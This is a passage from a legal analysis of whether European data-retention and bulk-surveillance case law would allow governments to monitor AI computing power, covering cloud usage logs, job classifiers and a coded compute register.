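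The Court probably did not mean the ban for hosts to be stricter than the telecom ban, although it referred to "personal data" and not just to traffic and location data. Read literally, the ruling would let a state make a phone company keep every customer's name but not a web host, which would be an odd result. If the telecom findings also apply to hosts, the exceptions in the table above should too, including the one for civil identity. France seems to have taken that view. Another decree of October 2021 in the Journal officiel de la République française still deals with the data that hosts must keep to identify people who create online content, and the yearly security orders also cover hosts.

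This part of the judgment matters most for compute monitoring because it shows that the Court's objection to blanket retention does not depend on a special law about telephones. A government can't avoid the objection merely by pointing out that cloud companies don't carry calls.

But the adjustments leave some room to defend a log of chip-hours. The French records showed who had put what online and when. A log of chip-hours reveals less about a person, and the Court assesses the seriousness of each intrusion separately. A government would still have to show, from the details of its own log, that the intrusion is less serious.

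### Is a company that rents out AI chips a host?

A cloud provider that rents out computing power is probably a hosting company in most cases. The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022 on online intermediaries, defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Its preamble gives cloud computing as an example. Someone who rents 2,000 chips to train a model also stores code, training data and saved copies of the model on the provider's disks.

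Some arrangements fall outside the definition. A landlord who supplies a building, power and cooling for a customer's own machines stores none of the customer's data. An AI company that trains models on its own chips does not provide computing to anyone else. National definitions can also be narrower. The French orders apply to companies that store users' material for the public to see, which a private training run does not involve.

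The Court discussed hosts because the French law named them, but the GDPR covers almost any company that handles personal data, whether or not it is a host. It allows companies to process this data when a law requires them to, and that law must be proportionate. A data centre landlord required to log personal data about every visitor's computing could therefore make much the same complaint as a host.

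The label matters more under Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Article 8 replaced a similar rule in the directive on electronic commerce. Under that rule, the Court refused in 2011 and 2012 to let a Belgian music royalties society force an internet provider and a social network to filter all their users' files for pirated music.

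A law that made cloud companies open every customer's code to look for forbidden training would almost certainly breach Article 8. A duty to report customers who use more than a set number of chips would have a reasonable chance of complying, because chip use is a fact about the provider's own machines, which the provider can count without looking at anything the customer stored. A duty to investigate is a more difficult case. If training above a certain size became illegal, and providers had to search for customers who split their runs to hide them, they would be actively looking for illegal activity among all their customers.

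Article 8 allows orders about specific cases, so an authority could ask a provider to examine a named account. Because Article 8 is ordinary legislation, the EU could also write an exception for compute monitoring into a later regulation, but that regulation would still have to comply with the Charter.

Other EU law already allows targeted access to some cloud records. According to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*, since 18 August 2026 judicial authorities in one member state have been able to order certain cloud companies in another to preserve or produce data. Companies generally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge deciding whether a blanket log is strictly necessary would ask why these orders were not enough. The government's best answer is that the orders serve criminal investigations, so they help only if somebody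 already suspects a crime and the provider still has the data.

### Scanning everyone's records

Since 2015 French intelligence law has allowed what officials call "the algorithm", software that scans connection data crossing operators' networks for behaviour that might be a "weak signal" of a threat, as France's Sénat puts it. The software does not name anyone at first, but if it finds a match, officials can identify the person.

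The Court treated the automated scanning as a particularly serious intrusion, although the government could argue that it spared nearly everyone because no official ever saw their data. The software checked all users, including those with no link to terrorism, and the records were personal data because officials could identify the people in them later. The companies ran the software themselves, but this made no difference because they did so at the state's request and using the state's criteria.

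The Court allows this kind of scanning only when a state faces a serious threat to national security of the kind that justifies blanket retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal list five further conditions:

1. The scanning lasts for a limited time.
2. The authority publishes general information about it.
3. A court or independent body can effectively review the decision to authorise it.
4. The models and criteria are fixed in advance, specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. They do not rely on sensitive data alone, and the authority re-examines them regularly.
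5. A person checks each positive result.

If the authority goes on to identify someone after a match, it must also tell that person once this no longer endangers its work.

Advocates of monitoring like the idea of software that classifies every job in a cloud as training or inference from its power use and network traffic, because nobody has to read the customer's code. Publishing general information about the software would be easy, and a legislature could arrange for judicial review. The time limit would raise the same problems as annual emergencies, because the software would be of little use unless it ran all the time.

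Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. The classifiers described earlier were 95% accurate at recognising AI jobs. Suppose a sorting program is equally accurate and wrongly flags 5% of harmless jobs. A provider runs 100,000 jobs a month, ten of which are large training runs that the regulator wants to know about. The program finds nine or ten of them but also flags about 5,000 harmless jobs, so roughly one flag in 530 is correct. The Court wanted criteria that identify people who might be under reasonable suspicion, and flags that are wrong more than 99% of the time do not create that suspicion.

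Scanning only large jobs reduces the number of false alarms. If 200 of the 100,000 jobs are above a size threshold, and these include all ten training runs, the same program raises nine or ten false alarms and about half its flags are correct. It also skips 99.8% of jobs, so it is much harder to describe as a scan of everybody. The provider's billing data would already show which jobs are that large.

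The criteria would also need frequent revision. Reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, has a model produce huge numbers of answers and adjusts it according to how good they are. Much of that work is inference, so a classifier built for older training methods could miss it. The software could not keep itself up to date by learning from new jobs, because the criteria have to be fixed in advance. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the Court excluded systems that can change their own criteria without human review. A classifier that engineers train once, freeze and test each year might satisfy that rule. But the Court also worried about programs whose results nobody can explain, an objection that would apply to many frozen classifiers too.

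The Court required human review because automated analysis always has some margin of error. At the least, a provider could not cut off a customer automatically because of a flag. The reviewer would also need evidence to assess. Power readings alone may not show whether a job was training, and asking to see the code would be a further intrusion. The argument for checking each result is weaker for a plain counter that stops a chip after a fixed number of operations.

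These conditions may be stricter than a court would demand for monitoring computing power. The French software could reveal what people read online, while the sorting program might reveal only that a company had trained a model. The case for applying the conditions would be strongest if the program examined individual chatbot users' requests.

Judges could also have to disregard such flags at trial. *La Quadrature* left the use of unlawfully retained evidence mostly to national law, but judges must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a field the judges do not know, and it is likely to decisively influence the findings. The output of a secret classifier that reads chip telemetry could easily meet all three criteria.

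### Does danger from advanced AI count as a threat to national security?

No European court seems to have answered this. In *La Quadrature* the Court defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social order, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism.

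Several parts of this definition favour a government worried about AI. It depends on what an activity could do to a country, with terrorism only as an example, and does not expressly require hostile intent. A threat can also qualify if it is foreseeable but not yet present. Using a model to design a biological weapon or shut down a power grid would easily fit the definition, and the French judges have already accepted cyberattacks as part of a qualifying threat. A system that escaped human control and endangered the whole population would also fit, if a court believed that was coming.

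The main difficulty for a government that cites AI as a national security threat would be proving the threat. The Court distinguishes threats to national security from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. In *G.D.* it added that the state must point to sufficiently concrete circumstances, and that even particularly serious crime does not qualify merely because it is serious. France could cite attacks and foiled plots. A government concerned about AI would want comparable evidence, such as a series of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or banks. Expert warnings about a system not yet built would be harder to use, although courts have other ways of dealing with uncertain catastrophes.

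A government might also have its best evidence for the kind of monitoring a court would be least willing to accept. The danger of people misusing finished models is easier to prove than the danger of losing control of a future model, but catching misuse requires records of what individual users ask, which are the most private records. Guarding against loss of control would require records of large training runs, which are much less intrusive.

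The case is weaker still because the state's log would cover only companies within its reach. The threat must face the member state that issues the order, but a dangerous model trained in another country would threaten that state just as much as one trained at home. A court could therefore doubt how much the log would help.

A general belief that AI is becoming dangerous probably would not justify a blanket log today, but specific evidence of an approaching attack might justify one kept for a short time. Threshold-based customer records may not need the exception, since they do not cover everyone.

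### When a state measure escapes EU law

Governments have also tried to avoid the ranking of aims. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. In *La Quadrature*, France and eight other governments argued that this put their retention laws outside the ePrivacy Directive. The Court of Justice held that a national security purpose alone does not make EU law inapplicable.

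As in *Tele2 Sverige*, EU law applies whenever a state makes private companies keep records or hand them over. If the state gathers the information itself and imposes no processing duties on providers, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply, and the collection is governed by national law, including the constitution, and the European Convention on Human Rights. EU rules on police data handling may still apply to some of that collection.

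Nearly all proposals for compute monitoring rely on cloud companies, chip makers or data centres to record something, so most would fall under EU law. EU law would probably not cover an intelligence service that estimated a data centre's activity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. A sealed government meter in a private data centre is harder to classify. The state would collect the readings, but the company would have to allow the meter to be installed and perhaps keep it connected. A court would have to decide whether that amounted to a duty to process data, and *La Quadrature* offers little guidance on this.

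Mildebrath and González Vidal report that member states want to exempt all retention for national security from EU law, and could try to do so by writing exclusions into a future retention law, the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR. The Charter would then bind member states in fewer cases, because fewer EU rules would apply to them.

Even that might not work. Some scholars argue that mass surveillance schemes restrict the freedoms of the EU's single market, and that a state restricting those freedoms must respect EU fundamental rights, though others reject this. The argument looks fairly strong for computing, because companies routinely rent chips across borders. A Dutch cloud company that had to log all its French customers' computing jobs could complain that France had made it harder to offer its services there, and a court hearing that complaint might also consider the customers' privacy.

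## The HADOPI ruling and the pending Belgian case: storing data in separate sets

Under the 2020 ranking of aims, a state could make internet providers keep everyone's IP addresses, but only to fight serious crime or protect national security. France was also using these addresses to catch people who shared films and music illegally, which is not usually a serious crime. In 2024 the Court of Justice allowed this, provided that internet providers store different kinds of data separately, in a way that prevents anyone from combining them into a profile. An adviser to the Court now wants to extend that approach to all traffic and location data. If the judges agree, a government might be able to defend a register of everyone's computing by pointing to how companies store the data.

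### The French anti-piracy scheme

The scheme is known as Hadopi, after the agency that ran it before merging into the media regulator Arcom. Agents of copyright holders monitor peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly, and record the IP addresses used to share protected works. They send Hadopi each address with the date, the time and the title of the work. Hadopi then asks the internet provider to identify the subscriber, and receives a name, contact details and a postal address. European Digital Rights' *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) reports several million of these automated requests a year.

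The subscriber gets a warning after the first detection and another after the second. After a third, Hadopi can refer the case to prosecutors. The lesser offence, gross negligence, carries a fine of up to €1,500, or €3,000 for repeat offenders. Counterfeiting carries up to three years in prison.

Four associations challenged the scheme in France, and the case exposed a conflict between the Court's rulings. Robinson (2025), in *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law*, explains that the Court had let states require providers to give copyright holders the identities of customers they wanted to sue. Its retention rulings then made it hard for providers to have the records they needed to do this. The Court considered the case so important that all 27 judges heard it, which is very rare.

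### Why separate storage changed the result

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 30 April 2024 that keeping everyone's IP addresses is not always a serious interference, because an IP address by itself mainly shows whose equipment made a connection. A state may therefore require companies to keep the addresses to fight ordinary crime, if the way they are stored rules out precise conclusions about private life. The Court explained that the laws it had judged in 2020 made companies keep IP addresses together with much other data, and that combining them could reveal a person's whole online life.

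National law must lay down four rules for storage:

1. Providers keep each category of data, such as names, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data, completely apart from the rest.
2. A secure and reliable computer system makes this separation "watertight" in practice.
3. Providers link an address to a name only by a technical process that leaves the separation intact.
4. A public authority other than the one seeking the data regularly checks that the separation works.

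EDRi compares the result to a black box where an official submits an address and a time and gets back a name. The provider must also delete the data once keeping them is no longer strictly necessary.

The Court also ruled that officials given access to an IP address may use it only to identify a suspect. They may not use it to track what the person does online, or tell anyone except prosecutors which files the person shared. The Court treats an address used in this limited way more like identity data than traffic data.

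This also changed when access needs prior review by a court or independent body. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* explains that access that does not seriously interfere with rights needs no such review, so Hadopi can send its first two warnings without it. By the third stage, Hadopi may have a list of titles one person has shared, which could hint at that person's sexuality, politics or health. A court or independent body must therefore approve before officials link the name to those titles again, and software alone cannot make that decision. An independent body must also regularly audit Hadopi's system, including how reliably it detects offences.

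The Court thought the scheme necessary because, as it had said in 2020, an IP address may be the only lead. EDRi replies that investigators could focus on the biggest uploaders and use slower methods, which would affect far fewer people. The Court considered those methods more intrusive for the people investigated.

When the case returned to France, the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, found that the scheme's data processing had to be reviewed, according to its *Protecting copyright from piracy*.

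### How far the ruling reaches

La Quadrature du Net, which brought the case, called the ruling a major U-turn that makes mass surveillance of the internet possible (*Surveillance and Hadopi*, 2024). That is too sweeping, because the ruling permits retention only if there is watertight separation between the sets of data, and EDRi doubts that internet providers currently store data that way. On a strict reading, the ruling makes some existing practice unlawful. EDRi fears that governments will cite the permission and ignore the condition.

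EDRi's stronger objection is that, while Hadopi knows little about the people it identifies, police who want the name behind an IP address have often already read what the person wrote or seen what they downloaded. The name lets them link that private information to an identified person. Separate storage at the internet provider doesn't prevent this, because the police already have the information.

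Mildebrath and González Vidal report that scholars disagree about whether the HADOPI ruling changed the Court's doctrine, refined it, or only addressed one unusual scheme. M. Maurer and E. Tuchtfeld think that the Court underestimated the intrusion and neglected milder alternatives, and that legislators should therefore be wary of using the judgment as a model. M. Rojszczak argues that the Court gave too little weight to what authorities can infer by combining data. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, supports the Court's assessment and says that freezing data after a crime is no real substitute for keeping everyone's IP addresses.

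### The Belgian case

Maciej Szpunar wrote two opinions in the *HADOPI* case as Advocate General, a member of the Court who advises the judges before they rule, and the Court largely followed him. On 3 September 2026 he gave another opinion, in *Académie Fiscale*, on the Belgian retention law of 2022. That case concerns rules that allow or require telecom companies to keep traffic and location data to deal with fraud, malicious use of networks and security breaches. It does not concern Belgium's targeting by area.

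Szpunar proposes extending the *HADOPI* reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), his approach would allow a state to require blanket retention if watertight separation prevented the different categories of data from being used together for as long as companies kept them. The way the data was stored would have to rule out precise conclusions about people's private lives, and retention would still have to be limited to what is strictly necessary.

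Belgium's law fails Szpunar's test because it covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation. It also lets companies decide, in some circumstances, which data they need and whether to keep them for longer, a rule he considers too vague. He adds that Belgian judges could not keep the unlawful rules in force temporarily, since only the Court of Justice can limit the temporal effects of its rulings.

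Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, explain that one of the Advocate General's reasons is practical. He worries about companies having to keep a separate set of data for each aim, such as national security or serious crime. Overlapping sets are a burden and create more opportunities for leaks and misuse.

Berthélémy, of EDRi, and Lund, of IT-Pol, accept that the law has become complicated, but blame the exceptions that the Court has granted to governments since 2020. They would simplify it by returning to stricter protection. They also object that his approach is hard to reconcile with the Court's settled view that retention is an interference in itself.

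Szpunar has a partial answer, because separation changes how the data is stored and does not rely only on limits on access. But it is easier to see how this works for IP addresses than for location data. A year of one phone's movements shows where its owner sleeps, works and worships, even if the provider stores them under a code and apart from all other data. To meet Szpunar's condition, a provider would probably have to split up each person's location history as well as separate it from their name.

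For years, governments have wanted more freedom to require data retention. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* reports a Danish Presidency note to that effect, and Mildebrath and González Vidal say most governments favour keeping data for about a year. Some experts advising the Commission would restrict access to the data but leave retention broad. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, replies that this would contradict the Court's rulings.

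Under Szpunar's approach, governments would not have to choose people or places to target, but some would have to change their laws. The law firm Matheson notes in *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* that Irish law requires security and restricts access, but has no express rule on keeping categories of data apart.

### Where the case and the new laws stand

The Court had not ruled in *Académie Fiscale* when Berthélémy and Lund wrote on 20 November 2026, and the opinion does not bind it.

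The European Commission had planned to propose a new retention law by the end of June 2026. In July, Mildebrath and González Vidal still described the proposal as only a possibility, and thought it had become less certain because at least one influential government had reservations. If the Court adopted Szpunar's reasoning, the Commission would have much more freedom in drafting the law.

Germany's government has proposed a narrower bill, which had not become law as of July 2026. Internet providers would keep customers' IP addresses for three months, along with some port numbers, which help to distinguish customers who share an address. Authorities could also have certain traffic and location data preserved for up to three months. The bill would let them ask who used an address when they already know what incriminating material the person posted or viewed, the situation that worries EDRi.

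### Two stores for computing records

Suppose a state required every company that rents out AI chips to keep a running total of each customer's computing over the past 90 days. The company would keep the totals in one store under random codes, and the customers' verified names and contact details in another. A separate matching service would hold the only table linking the two, and would release a name only on a judge's order. A judge could order this only after the customer's total had passed 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. About 320 H100s running for the whole 90 days would reach that total.

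With the rate used earlier, three invented entries in the usage store might look like this:

| Code | H100-hours in the past 90 days | FLOP | Can a judge order the name's release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K41 | 6 | 8.6×10^18 | No |
| K87 | 480,000 | 6.9×10^23 | No |
| K93 | 2,304,000 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes |

K41 is a student who rented one chip for an afternoon, and K87 is a robotics company. When K93 crossed the threshold, software would send the regulator that code and its usage total. The regulator would apply for an order, and the matching service would return only the name behind K93. The store would delete each day's usage data after 90 days, and an outside body would regularly test whether the data sets were still separate.

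*HADOPI* might not require a judge's approval, since a company's name and total computing use reveal little about anyone's private life. A court order would still be a sensible safeguard, because using a lot of computing power is not in itself evidence of an offence.

The comparison with *HADOPI* is imperfect. The French agency starts with an IP address that somebody has already seen sharing a protected work, and the provider looks up only that address. The compute register would have to check every customer's total to find out who had crossed the threshold. A critic could call this automated analysis of everyone, which the Court has allowed for telecom data only when there is a serious threat to national security. The government could reasonably reply that comparing one number with a fixed limit is much less intrusive, but the Court has not ruled on that distinction.

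The other problem is billing, because a cloud company needs names and usage together to send invoices. Even if an invoice showed only a price, anyone who knew the hourly rate could work out the chip-hours. The separation would protect customers only if the company also restricted access to its billing records and deleted the detailed ones once it no longer needed them. A court might also ask why the regulator could not simply request the billing records of very large customers.

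### Would the intrusion be less serious?

Retaining the register's data is probably not a serious interference, mostly because the register has no IP addresses, times of day, purposes or descriptions of jobs. A 90-day total can't show when someone observes the Sabbath or which documents a journalist was analysing. This argument would be fairly good even if the names and totals were stored in the same file.

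Storing the data in separate sets adds protection against leaks and curious employees. It works best for small customers, whose usage totals resemble those of thousands of others. Someone who stole the usage store could perhaps guess who K93 was, since few customers rent that much computing, but K93 is likely to be a company. It would worry mainly about competitors, and privacy law protects it less than it protects the student.

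The same design would do little to protect privacy in chatbot logs. A person's questions may contain names, addresses and medical details, so replacing the account name with a code would not hide who wrote them. Even without the text, the times of a year's requests could form a recognisable pattern.

### When a code still counts as personal data

A government might go further and argue that the regulator receives no personal data, only codes and numbers. The Court of Justice gave the leading judgment on coded data, *EDPS v SRB*, on 4 September 2025.

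The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

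The Court held that coded data remain personal data for an organisation that can match the codes to people, but may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of doing so. It also held that the Board's duty to tell people about recipients depended on the Board's own position when it collected the data. The Board could identify the authors, so it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

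On that reasoning, the student's total would remain personal data for the cloud company, which knows its customers. The company would have to tell customers if it intended to give the regulator coded totals. Whether the totals were personal data for the regulator would depend on its means of getting the customers' names.

In the older case of *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a visitor's changing IP address could be personal data for a website operator that had legal means to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. The Court added that a means does not count if the law prohibits it or if it is practically impossible. So a code might not be personal data for the regulator below the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, where nobody could lawfully order the name's release. Above the threshold, a code belonging to an individual probably would be. No court has tested this reading, and it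 would be weaker if the regulator could easily get the names through another power.

Winning this argument would help the government only with access, because the cloud company would still be retaining personal data on the state's orders.

### What the regulator would lose

Stronger privacy can also make the register less effective. If each cloud company assigned its own random codes, a developer could use 9×10^23 FLOP at each of twelve companies. The total, about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, would exceed the AI Act's threshold, but the register would show twelve unrelated customers and trigger no alert. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the same weakness in billing records generally, since each company sees only its own customers and none sees computing on chips that a developer owns.

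An independent body could issue each customer one code to use with every company. The regulator could then add up a customer's total across companies without learning the customer's name. But the code would also let the regulator follow each customer's computing from company to company, and a developer could still evade the count by setting up several firms. Detecting that requires comparing owners and payment details, which the two-store design is meant to hide from the regulator. Deleting usage records after 90 days would also leave none for investigators who discovered a dangerous model a year later.

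One compromise would be to issue the common code only to customers who use more than 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, about what 32 H100s perform running continuously. A developer would then need at least 100 separate accounts to hide all of a 10^25 FLOP run carried out in that period. The student would never receive a common code, and companies could leave customers that small out of the register.

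## The European Convention: bulk surveillance cases under Article 8

The coded register would come before the Court of Justice only if EU law applied to it. Nineteen Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, are outside the EU. Even within the EU, EU law does not cover some surveillance that intelligence services carry out themselves. The European Convention on Human Rights applies in both situations.

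Unlike the Luxembourg judges, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg starts by accepting that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. It then examines the safeguards at every stage, from first authorisation to final deletion. It has been much less tolerant of laws that make phone companies keep records on all their customers. A compute register could resemble either kind of surveillance, so a government would need to know which line of cases was likely to apply.

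### Two judgments on one day

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how American and British agencies collected communications. Civil liberties groups and journalists then brought the complaints that the Court decided in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was intercepting all the traffic on chosen internet cables and searching it with software. Some search terms, such as email addresses, pick out one person, and the Court calls these "strong selectors".

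*Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) concerned similar interception by Sweden's signals agency, the FRA. The applicant, a foundation that represents people in human rights cases, believed that the FRA might be reading its messages but could not prove it. A panel of seven judges unanimously found no violation in 2018. The foundation then took the case to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which decided both cases on 25 May 2021. It ruled against Britain unanimously and against Sweden by 15 votes to 2.

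The Court described bulk interception as a process that becomes more intrusive as it proceeds. First, an agency collects communications and discards some of them, which the Court did not consider a particularly significant interference. Software then searches the rest, an analyst examines the results, and the agency stores, uses or shares what it has learned. Article 8 applies throughout, but the need for safeguards is greatest when someone studies information about a particular person.

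The Court then listed eight matters that national law must clearly define.

| What the law must define | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for interception | Passed, though the grounds were broad | Passed |
| 2. Circumstances in which it may affect someone | Passed | Passed |
| 3. Authorisation | Failed: a minister approved warrants without seeing the categories of search terms, and searches for identifiable people needed no prior internal approval | Passed |
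| 4. Selecting, examining and using material | Weak: vague limits on what analysts could read | Passed, though the law should have required detailed logs |
| 5. Sharing with others | Passed | Failed: no duty to consider privacy before sending material abroad |
| 6. Duration, storage and deletion | Passed, though the rules should have stated the real storage periods | Weak: no general rule on deleting material without personal data |
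| 7. Independent supervision | Passed | Passed |
| 8. Independent review afterwards | Passed | Failed: complainants got no reasons, and the reviewer might have to judge its own work |

The Court weighs these points together, so a strong safeguard can make up for some weaknesses elsewhere. Britain had an independent commissioner, whose office inspected 970 warrants in 2016, and a tribunal that could see secret documents and order the destruction of records. The Court praised both but held that they could not make up for the lack of independent authorisation. Sweden had a special court to approve interception, with a lawyer or judge present to argue for privacy, but it lost because of weaknesses at later stages of the process.

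By then Britain had replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Voorhoof, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, 2021). Under that Act, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant.

### Did the Court make bulk surveillance normal?

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Britain and Sweden had broken the Convention, but wrote that the British judgment had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He thought the Court had confused usefulness with necessity. He also objected that Britain had not disclosed how many cables it tapped or how many search terms it used, and that the Court had not insisted on finding out. Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation had read secret files and concluded that no alternative could replace bulk interception, and the Court relied on that conclusion without seeing the files.

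Three other judges would have made each safeguard a minimum requirement, so that a state failing any one of them would lose the case. The majority required only internal approval for searches aimed at an identified person, but these three wanted a judge to approve them, because a colleague of the analyst requesting the search is unlikely to be impartial.

Some commentators were just as critical. Eliza Watt, a researcher in cyber law, argued on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2021) that the judgment looked like a victory for privacy but achieved almost exactly the opposite, and objected that it condoned the general usefulness of mass surveillance. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) adds that the Court no longer treats access to data as a separate interference. The Luxembourg rulings, by contrast, rest on judging retention and access separately.

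Governments defended bulk interception as a way of finding unknown threats. They argued that requiring reasonable suspicion would defeat this purpose, because an agency cannot show suspicion of someone it has not identified. The Dutch government added that targeted tapping can intrude more on the person concerned, because officials will probably analyse nearly everything they intercept, whereas analysts never see most of what a bulk system collects. According to the barrister Julian Milford (2021), the law gives states wide discretion over the type of system they choose, but less over its safeguards.

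The critics are right that the Court settled the main question in favour of governments, and on limited evidence. But the safeguards it requires are strict, and two countries with long traditions of oversight failed to meet them. A government that wanted similar treatment for compute monitoring would at least need an independent reviewer, like the British one, who had studied the secret evidence and compared monitoring with the alternatives.

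A state monitoring computing power would also have to explain why it needed bulk collection at home. The Court noted that bulk interception often concerns people abroad, whom a state cannot monitor by other means, and that less intrusive methods may be available within its own territory. A regulator can usually write to a cloud company in its own country or send an inspector.

### Records that companies must keep on everyone

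In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, decided in January 2022, the Court considered a law that made telecom companies keep everyone's communications data for six months. It held that general retention, and the authorities' access to the data, need the same kinds of safeguards as secret surveillance. Bulgarian judges had to approve access, but the law did not require officials to support their requests with evidence or judges to explain why access was necessary. The Court found a violation but did not rule that six-month retention was unlawful in itself.

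The Court went further two years later in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), which concerned a former judge whom a Slovenian court had convicted of taking bribes, partly on the basis of phone records. Slovenian law had made companies keep those records on everyone for 14 months. The Court treated this as a serious interference that called for stricter scrutiny, and found nothing in the law to limit retention to what was necessary. It held unanimously that the "systemic, general and indiscriminate" retention had breached Article 8. Because the retention was unlawful, accessing and using the data was also unlawful.

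The Court also reportedly remarked that governments had no empirical evidence that such retention was useful. The 2026 study linking retention laws with lower crime now gives them some, but the Slovenian law would still be open to the objection that it set no limits on whose data companies kept. ECHR Case Law's *Systematic and indiscriminate retention of telecommunications data* explains that Slovenian companies may now keep only what they need for billing and commercial purposes.

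The Court reached similar conclusions in two other judgments from 2024. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, it found a violation because a law required operators to keep communications data on all users. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, it condemned an extremely broad duty on internet services to store users' communications and help the authorities decrypt them (European Court of Human Rights (2024)). Voorhoof considers that ruling highly relevant to every country in the Convention system (Voorhoof (2024), in *Podchasov v. Russia and Škoberne v. Slovenia*). The ruling could matter for monitoring computing power because some cloud services encrypt a customer's work so that even the provider cannot read it. Banning such encryption so that inspectors could examine jobs would raise a similar objection, which a law could avoid by requiring only a count of chip-hours.

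The most relevant judgment of 2025 may be *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands*. Dutch prosecutors had tapped phones in criminal investigations and passed some of the material to the competition authority for use against companies. In April 2025 the Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8. The case suggests that one authority may lawfully give another evidence about a company, if the law provides for the transfer and the courts can review it. It does not support collecting records on everyone. No ruling since then appears to have replaced the eight points or reversed *Škoberne*.

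These cases make the Strasbourg court's position look much closer to the Luxembourg court's, at least where companies keep data on a state's orders. But Ravarani (2024), in *Case law on the data retention of electronic communications*, explains that the Convention, unlike the EU Charter, has no free-standing right to data protection. An applicant has to show that the records affect private life, home or correspondence, which would be almost impossible for a facility total.

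### Why Germany could register SIM cards

The Court had reached the opposite result in *Breyer v. Germany* in January 2020. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two civil liberties activists, challenged a German law that required phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. Patrick Breyer had also brought the Luxembourg case on changing IP addresses, but this time he lost by six votes to one.

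The law covered every customer, whether or not they had any connection to crime. But the identity records alone were not enough to build a profile of a person's life. The Court called the interference limited, though not trivial. It also gave Germany some discretion because European countries had no common approach to prepaid cards. German law listed the authorities that could request the data, allowed requests only when the data was needed, and provided for supervision by data protection authorities.

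Judge Carlo Ranzoni dissented. In *Big Brother Watch*, he and three colleagues repeated one of his arguments, that a rule against officials abusing a power is not in itself a safeguard, because somebody has to enforce it.

*Breyer* is good authority for making cloud companies verify who their customers are, but it is much less relevant to recording what those customers do. The 90-day total in the two-store register falls between a SIM registration and a phone record. For a large company, it seems closer to the SIM registration, since it shows only that the company does a lot of computing. A year of timed jobs under an individual's name would be closer to the phone records in *Škoberne*.

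If the register covered individuals, Article 8 would still apply even if the totals were stored under codes. In *Centrum för rättvisa* the Court repeated that storing data about someone's private life is an interference even if the data are coded and only a few people can interpret them. The codes could still make the interference less serious and count as a safeguard.

### What the eight points would demand of a compute authority

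If a national authority could secretly collect usage records from cloud companies and search them for hidden training runs, the eight points would apply roughly as follows.

1. **Grounds.** The law would have to name the dangers that justify monitoring. Sweden's list included the spread of weapons of mass destruction, military equipment and "similar specified products", and covered activities relevant to export controls even when they were legal. Pinto de Albuquerque thought this too vague, but the majority found it clear enough. Training above a stated number of FLOP would be clearer still. "AI safety" on its own would be a risky choice.

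2. **Circumstances.** A customer should be able to learn from the published law what kinds of computing the authority may monitor. The Court does not require a state to reveal when it is watching, so the authority could probably keep some detection methods secret. It could not rely on a secret law.

3. **Authorisation.** A body independent of the government would have to approve the operation before it began. It need not be a court, but an AI safety institute inside a ministry could not approve its own monitoring. The approving body would need to know the purpose, the companies or data centres involved and the categories of search. "Customers who used more than 10^24 FLOP in 90 days" would be one such category.

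4. **Selection and examination.** Looking up a named person's account would be the equivalent of using a strong selector. An official would have to record why it was necessary, and someone else would have to check those reasons first. The law itself should require a log of every search.

5. **Sharing.** The law would have to say when the authority could send records abroad. Before doing so, the authority would need to consider the effect on privacy and make sure that the recipient could store the records securely and limit further disclosure. An independent body should oversee these transfers. This would be a central issue for any international monitoring system, and it is one on which Sweden failed.

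6. **Duration and deletion.** Permission would need an end date. British national security warrants and Swedish permits both lasted up to six months before renewal. The authority would also need deletion rules for company records, because the Court held that keeping intercepted material without personal data can still affect a company's correspondence. A bare usage total is probably not correspondence, but a copy of messages or files sent between two companies could be.

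7. **Supervision.** Independent inspectors would need access to the authority's records and the power to deal with breaches. Sweden's inspectorate can order the agency to stop collecting data or destroy them. Inspectors of computing would also need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a classifier flagged the right jobs.

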